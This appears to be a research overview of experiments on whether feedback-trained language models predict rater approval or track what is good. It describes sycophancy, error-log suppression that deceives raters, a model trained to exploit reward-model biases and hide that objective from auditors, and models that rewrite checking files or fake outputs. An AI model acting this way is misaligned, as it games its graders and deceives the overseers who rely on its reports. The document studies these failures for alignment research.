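# Experiments to tell whether feedback-trained models predict approval or track what is good

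## Two things a model could learn from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks where people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write down what makes it good. The training makes a model better at producing answers that people approve of. It may do so by teaching the model to produce good answers, or by teaching it what the people judging it will like. Both lead to the same answers as long as those people judge correctly, but to different answers when they make mistakes. Mistakes become more likely as models take on work that people find hard to check.

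A *rater* is a person or system that judges a model's outputs, and developers use those judgments to train the model. A *grader* is an automated rater, such as a suite of software tests or a second model that assigns scores.

### How training on ratings works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard training recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. The recipe starts with a base model, which has learned to do little more than continue text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one large base model gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers first train the base model on example questions with good answers until it reliably responds in that format.

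Then the ratings come in. For each of many prompts, developers sample two or more answers from the model and ask raters which one they prefer. Nobody could read every answer that the later training produces, so developers use these comparisons to build a *reward model*: a second model, often a copy of the first with its output replaced by a single number, that predicts raters' judgments. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, its predicted probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

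$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all the comparisons. If the reward model puts one answer two points ahead, the loss is about 0.13 when the rater chose that answer and about 2.13 when the rater chose the other one. Training therefore pulls the scores toward the rater's choice, and the formula has no term for which answer was better.

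In the last stage, the model writes answers to a wide range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert calls the score "at best a proxy objective". With enough optimization, the model finds bad answers that score well, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

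Few leading models now learn from human comparisons alone. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that dates from 2024. In this method, a program checks the output, for example by comparing a final number with the answer key or by running tests on code. AI models also do some of the rating that people used to do. The problem remains, because a test suite can pass a broken program, as can a human reviewer.

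### The two hypotheses

*Goodness-tracking* is the hypothesis that a model chooses outputs by what is in fact good. *Approval-prediction* is the hypothesis that it chooses outputs by what its raters would approve of, given the time and knowledge they actually have. What raters would approve of after unlimited study might be much closer to what is good.

Suppose an online shop's invoices show the wrong total whenever an order includes a refund, and a customer has sent in one such order. A coding model could correct the way the program stores refunds, which fixes the bug but takes sixty lines across three files. Or it could submit a four-line patch that recognizes the customer's order and prints the right total for it. A careful reviewer tries a second order with a refund, sees the patch fail, and rejects it. With this reviewer, a goodness-tracking model submits the sixty-line fix because it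 works, and an approval-predicting model submits the same fix because it will pass review. More reviews like this one would not reveal any difference between the two models.

Now suppose the reviewer is in a hurry and tries only the order from the complaint. Both fixes give the right total, and the reviewer prefers the short, tidy one. The goodness-tracking model still submits the sixty lines, while the approval-predicting model submits the patch. An input for which the approved answer and the good answer differ is a *disagreement case*. Nearly every experiment on the question needs a supply of these cases, which is difficult because the experimenters have to know the good answer when the raters do not.

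A model is predicting approval if what it submits depends more on what it has learned about passing review than on the state of the invoices. This requires neither malice in the model nor general carelessness in the raters.

### Earlier names for the contrast

Ajeya Cotra introduced the contrast with a story about hiring in a 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, without résumés or references, using only interviews and work trials that the child designs. Some applicants are "saints", who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are "sycophants", who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Both can do well in the trials because the child judges the results. In AI, a sycophant is a model that single-mindedly pursues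 human approval. Cotra's example is a financial adviser that moves its clients into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent.

The candidate pool also includes "schemers", who have their own plans for the company and behave well only to get the job. They complicate a two-way division because a schemer, like a sycophant, picks its outputs by what its raters would approve while someone is watching. The two differ in their motives and in what they do once approval stops mattering. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) deliberately groups them together. It defines *reward-seeking* as having some notion of a grader and letting beliefs about what earns reward steer behavior, which a model can do to a greater or lesser degree. The definition applies whether the model values reward for itself or as a means to something else. Approval-prediction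 also covers both types, because it is a claim about how a model picks its outputs.

Paul Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, also from 2021, applies the contrast to answering questions. The "intended policy" is to answer honestly to the best of the model's ability, and the "instrumental policy" is to game whatever measure the training uses, for instance by predicting how a human would answer. From years of conversations, Christiano had the impression that many of the machine learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment were counting on smart enough models to generalize in the intended way, which is an empirical guess about which policy training produces.

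*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, gives this version its most exact form. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Its developers add a component, the "reporter", that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and train it on situations that people can judge with confidence. The reporter might be a *direct translator*, which puts what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms and so reports what a human *should* believe. Or it might be a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions and so reports what a human *would* believe. If a thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens, the direct translator answers that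 the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there, since a person looking at the screen would think so.

These pairs of names are related but not quite synonymous. Saints and sycophants differ in their goals, whereas a translator and a simulator differ in how they compute an answer. A model could answer every factual question as a translator does and still choose its actions to please people.

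### Whose approval

"Approval" can mean at least three things, and experiments often mix them. It can mean approval from the user in the current conversation. It can mean approval from the raters whose judgments shaped the model, who may have finished their work months earlier and never see this conversation. It can also mean a favorable result from an automated grader, such as a reward model in training, a scoring script in a test, or a monitoring system in deployment.

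The invoice bug shows how much these can differ. Suppose the user is convinced that the fault lies in the rounding of cents. A fix to the rounding would please the user, but the training raters may have marked models down for giving in to mistaken users, in which case they would disapprove of it. A test suite passes any code that prints the expected totals, whether the fix changes the rounding or the refunds.

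For this reason, we cannot tell whose approval, if anyone's, a model is following just by observing whether it shows *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy. A model that contradicts the user may be tracking the truth, or it may be predicting the approval of raters who disliked flattery. If it flatters the user instead, it may be aiming for that user's approval, or it may have learned that raters tended to reward flattery in general.

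Human raters and the reward model built to imitate them can also rate the same text differently. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point to language models whose text scored very highly under the learned reward function but badly with human raters. Such a model has moved away from both what people approve of and what is good. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat the grader, the user and the developer as separate authorities whose preferences an experiment can set against each other. To them, the honest alternative to reward-seeking is doing what the developer or the user intends.

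### Truth as a stand-in for goodness

Most experiments replace goodness with a property that can be checked, such as whether a statement is true, a proof is valid, or a program works. Experimenters do this because they can only build a disagreement case if they know the rater is wrong, which is much easier to establish for an arithmetic problem than for a piece of advice.

Much of what raters judge has no answer key. Lambert gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to practice, sleep and stop overthinking it; another says that the panic is a normal reaction and suggests a single quick run-through. No fact settles which reply is correct, and how good either one is depends largely on how the reader reacts. The two hypotheses are hard even to state separately for outputs like these, and experiments that use truth as the measure leave such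 outputs out.

Christiano and colleagues offer some grounds for thinking that the substitution loses less than it seems to. They note that whether a camera shows the real scene is a fact about the world that people can easily understand. They also argue that honest answers to even the narrowest factual questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function (a ranking of outcomes to pursue) for a very powerful AI. Honesty about facts would then be a foundation for good conduct, but a model could still be honest without behaving well. The coding model, for example, might submit its patch even though it fails on every other refund, then admit the failure when asked.

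### A bundle of habits

A model might also track neither goodness nor approval. Training could leave it with a collection of habits that each earned reward in some setting, but no overall aim. Much of this view comes from Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, where Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls such a collection a "kludge" and considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a reward model's score. This agent could earn full reward through a few separate tendencies with the right weights. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives the examples of hardcoding the expected test results and flattering users. Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce such habits or a general pursuit of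 reward.

A learned habit can look very much like predicting approval. Ngo and colleagues recount an early experiment in which people rated a simulated robot claw on grabbing a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it seemed to be grasping the ball, and the raters rewarded it. The system had plainly not learned to grasp, but it need not have had any notion of a rater either, because a habit of moving the claw to that spot would have earned the same reward.

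New information about the raters can help distinguish a model that predicts approval from one that follows a habit. Suppose the coding model has learned to write short patches with confident summaries because reviewers approve them, and then learns that reviewers now run a full set of refund orders. It should switch to the sixty-line fix if it was predicting approval, but keep writing short patches, which now fail, if it was following a habit. A model that reproduces its raters' mistakes is therefore evidence against purely tracking what is good, but much weaker evidence for predicting approval, because a habit could produce the same mistakes.

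Mixtures are possible too, and perhaps likely. Ngo and colleagues expect that a model may learn several goals at once, including some intended ones. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs.

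### Tools of the experiments

Some experiments only compare a model's answers. Others alter the model or look inside it, with four tools that come up repeatedly.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use *steering*, in which they add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and see how its behavior changes.

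A *model organism* is a model researchers train to have a known disposition, to check whether a test detects it. For example, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please its grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership, and checked that their method could identify each model's disposition.

*Synthetic document finetuning* trains a model further on invented articles, memos and similar texts that treat a claim as true, so that the model comes to believe it. Researchers can use it to change what a model believes about its raters without stating the claim in the prompt, where a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize that it is being tested.

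## Why feedback data alone cannot separate the two

### The likelihood argument

A developer who wants to know which hypothesis describes a model might start with the record of its training: the prompts, the model's answers and the ratings. Bayes' rule gives the weight of that record. Write $H_A$ for approval-prediction, $H_G$ for goodness-tracking and $D$ for the answers the model gave. Then

$$\frac{P(H_A \mid D)}{P(H_G \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_A)}{P(H_G)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_A)}{P(D \mid H_G)}.$$

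The last factor, the *likelihood ratio*, is the probability of those answers under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Where the raters judge correctly, both hypotheses predict the same answer with the same probability, so each case contributes a factor of 1. Someone who began at even odds should therefore still be at even odds after a million such cases.

Cases where the approved answer differs from the good one provide far stronger evidence than cases where the two match. Suppose a model of either kind gives the other kind's answer in 10% of these cases. If it gives the approved answer in one case, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1 in favor of approval-prediction. Five independent cases with the same outcome give $9^5$, or 59,049 to 1. Even someone who had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against approval-prediction would now favor it by about 59 to 1. If the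 model instead gave three approved answers and two good ones, the ratio would be only 9 to 1.

Developers can correct some kinds of mislearning by adding training cases where the intended goal and the learned one conflict. One well-known game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, and the usual remedy is to add levels where running right doesn't reach the coin. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader earns full reward on the new cases too. If the raters get a new case wrong, the reward favors the approved answer over the good one. If the developers notice and correct the rating, the approved answer is the good answer again, and the ratio returns to 1. Someone who later found out which ratings were wrong could learn a lot from those cases, but that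 knowledge would have to come from outside the feedback.

### Why five cases are rarely worth 59,049 to 1

The figure assumes that slips are independent, which they usually aren't. Suppose the five cases are five invoices from the shop with the refund bug. A goodness-tracking model that has overlooked how the program stores refunds will submit the four-line patch every time. If there is a 5% chance that one such misconception affects every case, a goodness-tracking model has at least a 5% chance of giving five approved answers. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 20 to 1, however many invoices the experimenters use. More varied cases help, since a single misconception is less likely to affect them all.

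The ratio also compares only two hypotheses. A model with a habit of writing short patches would also submit the patch on all five invoices. If goodness-tracking, approval-prediction and the habit each start with a probability of one third, with the same 10% slip rate and independent slips, then after five patches the probability of goodness-tracking is close to zero and the other two are just under 50% each. More invoices of the same sort will never separate those two.

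*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) generalizes the point to any finite set of behavioral tests. If a model's behavior can depend on cues correlated with being tested, several hypotheses may fit every tested case and still predict different behavior elsewhere. Even two classifiers that agree on every input can compute their answers differently. The argument assumes that the hypothesis space includes such rivals, which is plausible for a large language model. But this does not establish how probable any particular rival is, and a rival that fits the data only through a contrived exception deserves little weight.

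### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters' mistakes discussed so far have been arbitrary. In practice, many happen because the rater did not see everything the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF rewards in that situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In their setup, an agent passes through a sequence of states $\vec{s}$, and the sequence has a true value $G(\vec{s})$, its *return*. The rater sees only an observation $O(\vec{s})$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B$, which assigns a probability to each sequence that might have produced the log. The rater then compares two logs by their expected returns under that belief, with the same sigmoid formula that reward models use. Ordinary RLHF treats these comparisons as if the rater had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, and logs that depend only on what happened, it learns the following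 score, up to a constant:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B\big(\vec{s}\,' \mid O(\vec{s})\big)\, G(\vec{s}\,').$$

This is the value of what the rater believes happened. A human simulator guarding the diamond would use the same quantity, while a direct translator would use $G$. If the rater could see every state, the comparisons would determine $G$ up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy.

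In one of their examples, an agent setting up a computer has installed a graphics driver and may now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. If it tries, it can let error messages go to the log or add a command that suppresses them. If the installation succeeds, the log shows the success either way, and the total return is 11. If it fails, the return is −4 with the errors logged and −5 with them hidden, because the user dislikes concealment. If the agent stops after the driver, the return is 1.

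Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log shows only the driver, the rater considers it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failure, so the rater values the log at ½(1) + ½(−5) = −2.

| Action | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Try, with errors logged | ½(11) + ½(−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, with errors suppressed | ½(11) + ½(−5) = 3 | ½(11) + ½(−2) = 4.5 |

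Training on these ratings favors suppressing the errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that raters overestimate the resulting policy more than they overestimate the truly best policy, and also rate it higher. This can happen even with a suspicious rater. With these numbers, suppression gets the higher rating unless the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

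A very suspicious rater creates a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The best choice is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1, but this leaves a silent log, which the rater values at 0.9(−5) + 0.1(1) = −4.4. An openly logged attempt has a true value of −2.5, and the rater values it at −2.5 too. The rater would value a suppressed attempt slightly lower, at −2.86. Training therefore favors the openly logged attempt, even though it will probably fail. This is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up true value to make raters underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have been enough, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

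They prove that if training favors a policy that is not truly best over one that is, the favored policy must show at least one of these failures. A policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus raters' average overestimate, minus their average underestimate. A policy with lower true value can therefore look better only if raters overestimate it more or underestimate it less. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality, in which the extra error in the worse policy's favor must be at least as large as its shortfall in true value. In the first CUDA example, the extra error is 1.5 and the shortfall is 0.5.

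Lang and colleagues also ran small simulations with a synthetic rater. The trained agents suppressed errors in the first setting and made the doomed attempt in the second. Real training has limited data and rarely reaches the optimum, so the theorem is best read as describing the direction in which ratings push training. The theorem also concerns only behavior. As with the robot claw, a mere habit that produced the same behavior would earn the same reward.

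### Correcting for what the rater believed

If raters reward what they believe happened, developers could try to credit each rating to those beliefs instead of to the actual events. For example, if a rater praises the robot claw when it is only hovering in front of the ball, and the developers know the rater thought it had grasped the ball, they can record the praise as being for grasping.

Even exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to determine the rater's values. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values. A large bonus for success with suppression, offset by a penalty for success without it, would fit every rating the user could give, and an agent trained on those values would keep suppressing errors. Lang and colleagues call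 this remaining freedom in the values the *ambiguity*. When they reran four simulated settings with the rater's beliefs correctly built into the learning, the agent found the best policy in three but kept suppressing errors in the first CUDA setting.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask when the ambiguity disappears. They assume that people judge behavior by *features*, such as whether code is valid or has a security hole, rather than by picturing every state of a computer. Their *human belief model* specifies how strongly each feature is really present in a piece of behavior $\xi$, written $\lambda(\xi)$, and how strongly the rater believes it to be present after seeing an observation $o$, written $\epsilon(o)$. It can also include prior knowledge about which values are possible. The rater attaches a weight to each feature, and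 $R$ is the list of weights. The true value and the rating are then

$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle, \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle,$$

where the brackets mean multiplying each feature's strength by its weight and adding up. The same weights appear in both formulas. Developers can therefore look for weights that explain the ratings and apply them to the features that are really there.

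A belief model is *complete* if any two sets of weights that would produce the same ratings also give the same true values to everything the agent could do. The feedback then determines the true values, even though some ratings are mistaken. A belief model is complete whenever one can build the true features of any possible behavior by adding and subtracting the feature lists that the rater believed in on various occasions.

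Lang and Forré illustrate this with a reviewer who judges blocks of code on four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The reviewer misses a vulnerability in one valid block and sees none in the others. The ratings then contain no information about the weight on vulnerabilities, so even values that *reward* vulnerable code fit them perfectly. Suppose the reviewer also rates another valid block and notices its vulnerability. If the first block gets a score of 2 and this one gets −3, the weight on vulnerabilities must be −5, because the vulnerability is the only difference in what the reviewer believed about the two blocks. The first block's correct score is therefore also −3, although the reviewer never found its flaw. Developers can correct for a flaw that raters often miss, as long as the raters sometimes recognize that kind of flaw and the developers know when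 they did.

That last condition is hard to meet. A reviewer who approves the four-line patch may believe that it works, or may know that it doesn't and prefer short code anyway, and the approval is the same in both cases. Lang and colleagues note that we can't learn both what people value and how they choose from their choices without further assumptions. A belief model whose only feature is "goodness" is useless for a more basic reason. It fits any feedback, but the developers could write it down only if they already knew how good everything is.

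Lang and Forré relax the requirement. Developers could use a broader model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every pairing of true values and ratings that the true model allows. If the broader model is complete, it recovers the right values. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a capable AI model, using a prompt or an earlier training checkpoint to imitate what the human fails to notice. They call this imitation the most speculative part of the proposal. Li and colleagues object that belief models of this kind need belief states specified by hand, which do not carry over to open-ended tasks. The objection applies directly to the 2024 work. The covering proposal is meant to avoid specifying them by hand, but Lang and Forré offer no experiments, so it is unknown whether it succeeds.

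Correcting the ratings would give developers a better training signal. They would still not know whether a model they had already trained predicts approval or tracks what is good, because a model can learn to predict corrected ratings just as it can learn to predict uncorrected ones.

### What a separating experiment needs

An experiment needs cases where raters approve of the wrong answer, and ordinary prompts may produce very few. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a working paper, analyzes two possible worlds whose true rewards differ only where the feedback is wrong. How hard it is to tell the worlds apart depends on how common those situations are, how biased the raters are, and how much the two rewards differ. If raters approve of the wrong answer on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such case. Experimenters therefore have to find or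 construct these cases, then check that the raters do approve of the wrong answer.

They also need a source of truth that is independent of the ratings, such as an answer key, a bug they planted, or the full log of a run when the raters saw only part of it. Asking the same raters again isn't enough, since they may repeat their mistake. The model must also be able to find the truth. If it cannot work out why the invoices are wrong, it may submit the patch as its best attempt at a fix, and the case is then evidence only of a lack of skill.

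Finally, the experiment needs a control for other explanations, especially habits. One way is to hold the task fixed and vary only what the model believes about the reviewer. For the invoice bug, the three hypotheses then predict three different patterns:

| Hypothesis | Reviewer tries only the customer's order | Reviewer tries other refund orders |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness-tracking | Sixty-line fix | Sixty-line fix |
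| Approval-prediction | Four-line patch | Sixty-line fix |
| Habit of short patches | Four-line patch | Four-line patch |

A model that switches might still be trying to serve the shop, taking the reviewer's way of checking as a hint about what the shop wants. To test this, experimenters can attribute the same preference to someone who has no part in the grading and see whether the model follows it just as readily.

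## Training on raters with known, planted biases

Experimenters can create disagreement cases by planting known errors in a rater. Suppose an automated rater gives extra points to any recipe that contains chocolate. Every request for onion soup is then a disagreement case, because adding chocolate would raise the score but make the soup worse.

A planted error has to be systematic for a model to learn from it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, counts an error as systematic if a feature of the answer, such as a certain word or layout, triggers it. A random error depends only on whether the answer was correct, so a model cannot learn to trigger it.

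If a model puts chocolate in the soup after this training, the reward worked, but the model may have learned only a habit about chocolate. Experimenters can test for this by telling the model about many rater errors, rewarding it for exploiting most of them, and leaving the rest out of the reward training. Separate habits for the rewarded errors would not lead the model to exploit the others, so if it exploits them too, it has probably learned something more general, such as doing what raters like.

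### Teaching a model about 52 errors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They wanted a model with reward-model sycophancy, which they define as doing whatever the model believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows that users don't want it. They invented 52 errors for reward models to make. These fictional reward models give higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate and Python code with camelCase variable names (Python programmers normally use snake_case), and lower ratings to health advice that suggests seeing a doctor.

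The first stage was synthetic document finetuning. Another Claude model wrote 522,670 articles, memos, chat logs and similar texts, set in a world where an Oxford study had found the 52 errors in reward models across the industry. The instructions for writing them stressed that users did not share the reward models' preferences. A model that learned the content of these texts would therefore have learned both that chocolate raises the score and that the user would rather not have it. On multiple-choice questions about this world, the trained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for the original Haiku.

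Marks and colleagues then set five errors aside. According to the documents, reward models

- prefer Spanish answers that contain a color word;
- like a poem to be followed by extra rhymes about the task of writing it;
- penalize any mention of climate change in discussions of the environment;
- prefer Chinese answers that compliment the user;
- like legal discussions to end by urging the user to call 911 if they have witnessed a crime.

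The team needed examples of a model exploiting the other 47 biases. They told the document-trained model to maximize its reward-model score and let it plan each answer in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the plan, removed examples where a held-back bias could have applied, and finetuned the model on the remaining 74,177 questions and answers. These examples included odd recipes and code but no explanation of them.

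The last stage was 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A simulated reward model rewarded a response for each of the 47 errors it exploited and did not score the five held-back errors. It also heavily penalized any answer that mentioned reward-model errors, because the team wanted a model that would hide its objective from auditors.

### Results on the held-back errors

The team measured how often the model exploited an error when it could. The starting rates were above zero because ordinary recipes sometimes contain chocolate.

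| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-back errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After finetuning on examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The margins of error are between two and four points. Exploitation of the held-back errors rose by 28 points, although no stage deliberately rewarded it. The documents alone changed little, partly because the team put a special tag before each one, which kept the model from reproducing the documents' style elsewhere. Without the tag, the documents alone did raise exploitation.

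The most informative comparison is with a model that went through the same later stages but was never trained on the documents about graders. Its rate on the held-back errors rose only from 17% to 20%. If the later stages alone had produced a general tendency to make irrelevant additions, this model should have developed it too. The other model's generalization therefore depended mostly on those documents.

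The team found a possible leak, however. A manual review turned up a few training examples that exploited held-back errors, because the automatic filter had misjudged them. The model trained without the documents also learned the trained errors less well, so the documents might simply have made it easier to learn from the leaked examples. To check, the team skipped the finetuning stage, where the leak was, and went straight from documents to reinforcement learning. Exploitation of the held-back errors still rose. This test doesn't fully rule out training on held-back errors either, since a response that happened to exploit a trained error and a held-back one together would have earned reward. Marks and colleagues think such pairings would most likely arise because the model already associated both errors with pleasing reward models. Results were similar when the team held back two other sets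 of five errors.

None of these checks rules out another explanation. The documents presented the 52 behaviors as the findings of a single study, so the model might have learned to do whatever was on the study's list. It would then behave the same way even if the list had nothing to do with grading.

### Crossing training with attribution

To deal with this, the team tested preferences that weren't on any list. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as a liking for code blocks, the word "riveting" or references to Harry Potter. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer catered to the new preference. In the controls, the article attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. The score is how often the model catered to the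 preference when it was attributed to reward models, minus the average rate for the other four groups.

The score was close to zero for the original Haiku and the document-trained model, and it rose during the later stages. The total increase was 11 percentage points.

These tests are most of a two-by-two design, in which one factor is whether training rewarded a behavior and the other is who is supposed to like it. Take camelCase as the trained behavior and Harry Potter references as the new one. The possible explanations predict different patterns of high and low rates:

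| Explanation | camelCase, liked by reward models | camelCase, liked by mathematicians | Harry Potter, liked by reward models | Harry Potter, liked by mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness-tracking | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Separate habits | High | High | Low | Low |
| Following any stated preference | High | High | High | High |
| Approval-prediction | High | High | High | Low |

Only approval-prediction produces a gap between the last two columns. The camelCase columns confirm that the training worked. Without them, low rates for Harry Potter could mean that the model had learned only habits or that it had learned nothing. Marks and colleagues tested every combination except a trained behavior attributed to an outsider.

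Suppose a model mentions Harry Potter in 2% of answers when no article recommends it, in 8% when articles say mathematicians like it, and in 20% when they say reward models do. Suggestibility then accounts for six points of the 18-point increase, and the connection to grading accounts for the other twelve.

A model that predicts approval might treat raters as sharing the mathematicians' taste, which would shrink the gap. The score also rose somewhat in the model that never saw the documents, which Marks and colleagues could not explain, so part of the 11 points may have another cause. They left users out of the control group because they expected a chat model to treat users' preferences specially, so the score distinguishes graders from bystanders but not from users.

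### The replication on Llama

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model with downloadable weights. They used the same documents but replaced the later stages with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. For each prompt, they sampled six answers, instructing the model to exploit the errors in four of them. They counted the errors each answer exploited and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. They again held back five errors.

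Preference training increased exploitation of both trained and held-back errors. Plain finetuning on the high-scoring answers increased exploitation of the trained errors but lowered exploitation of the held-back ones from its level after training on the documents. In the original experiment, finetuning had raised exploitation of the held-back errors from 20% to 34%.

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter may have missed examples in which the answer could have exploited a held-back error but did not. Finetuning trains the model to imitate whole answers, so these examples would have taught it not to exploit those errors. They would have affected DPO less, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers, and usually neither one exploited a held-back error. If this explanation is right, a model can fail the held-back test because of a flaw in its training data, even if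 training would otherwise have taught it to seek approval.

The test with news articles gave a much weaker result. Llama catered to reward models only slightly more than to the other groups, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. So the simpler explanation is still possible for Llama, that it learned to do what the Oxford study listed and has little tendency to cater to graders' other preferences.

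The replication also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations down into many *features*, each of which tends to respond to certain kinds of content. One feature was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, wrote pointless decimals or tacked on movie recommendations. It was also active on the documents about reward-model errors. This suggests that these behaviors share some internal mechanisms. But the feature also responds to chemistry terms and other technical content, and its activity alone doesn't show that it causes the behaviors.

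### How hard the disposition is to find

Marks and colleagues also asked four teams, who did not know how the model had been trained, to find out what was wrong with it. Reinforcement learning had made the model less open about reward-model errors, which it mentioned in 3% of its answers to probing prompts, down from 39%. Three teams had the training data and the model's weights, and all three worked out the objective, the fastest in 90 minutes. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed after more than 70 researcher-hours.

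The fourth team noticed plenty of strange behavior but could not rule out the habit explanation, that someone had trained the model directly on each quirk. With the training data, the team could have ruled this out for the held-back behaviors, since the data was supposed to contain no examples of them. A held-back test therefore works only for people who know what the model was trained on. The successful teams relied on finding documents that described the errors outright, which real auditors may not have.

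### Errors that nobody mentions to the model

The main limit of these experiments is that the researchers taught the models about the graders' errors. They trained Haiku on half a million documents describing those errors and on examples from a model instructed to maximize its score. The result shows that a model can learn to seek approval in a general way, but not that ordinary training produces such a model. When the researchers removed the documents, most of the generalization disappeared. A commercial model could pick up similar knowledge from public research on flawed reward models, though it might not act on that knowledge.

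Several studies from 2024 to 2026 plant errors in the feedback without telling the model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals. When the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models began their answers with that word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python" instead, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The models wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output.

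The model's behavior in the second case looks more like a habit than an understanding of the checker. The reward strengthened a whole style of answering that happened to include the word, whereas a model that had worked out the rule could have added just that word to an otherwise normal solution. Random errors at moderate rates only slowed learning.

Models do not always learn to exploit a planted bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge and added a bonus in each training run for one arbitrary feature, such as certain words or answers that praised themselves. Their 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones.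 In the worst case, the model scored 36.1 on a test of medical answers after training with a bonus for self-praise, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a different kind of loophole. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target number, but could also edit the file that checked the result. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The team then took the models that had not cheated and, before reinforcement learning, finetuned them on some 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Most of the larger ones then learned to cheat, and one did so on 96% of problems.

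The 96% model almost always cheated by rewriting the checking file, as the stronger model had sometimes done in the examples. A model that had discovered cheating by itself instead changed the target number to one it could reach. Each model kept to its own method, which is consistent with a habit. But Khalifa and colleagues also found that the cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems, so the habit was not confined to one puzzle.

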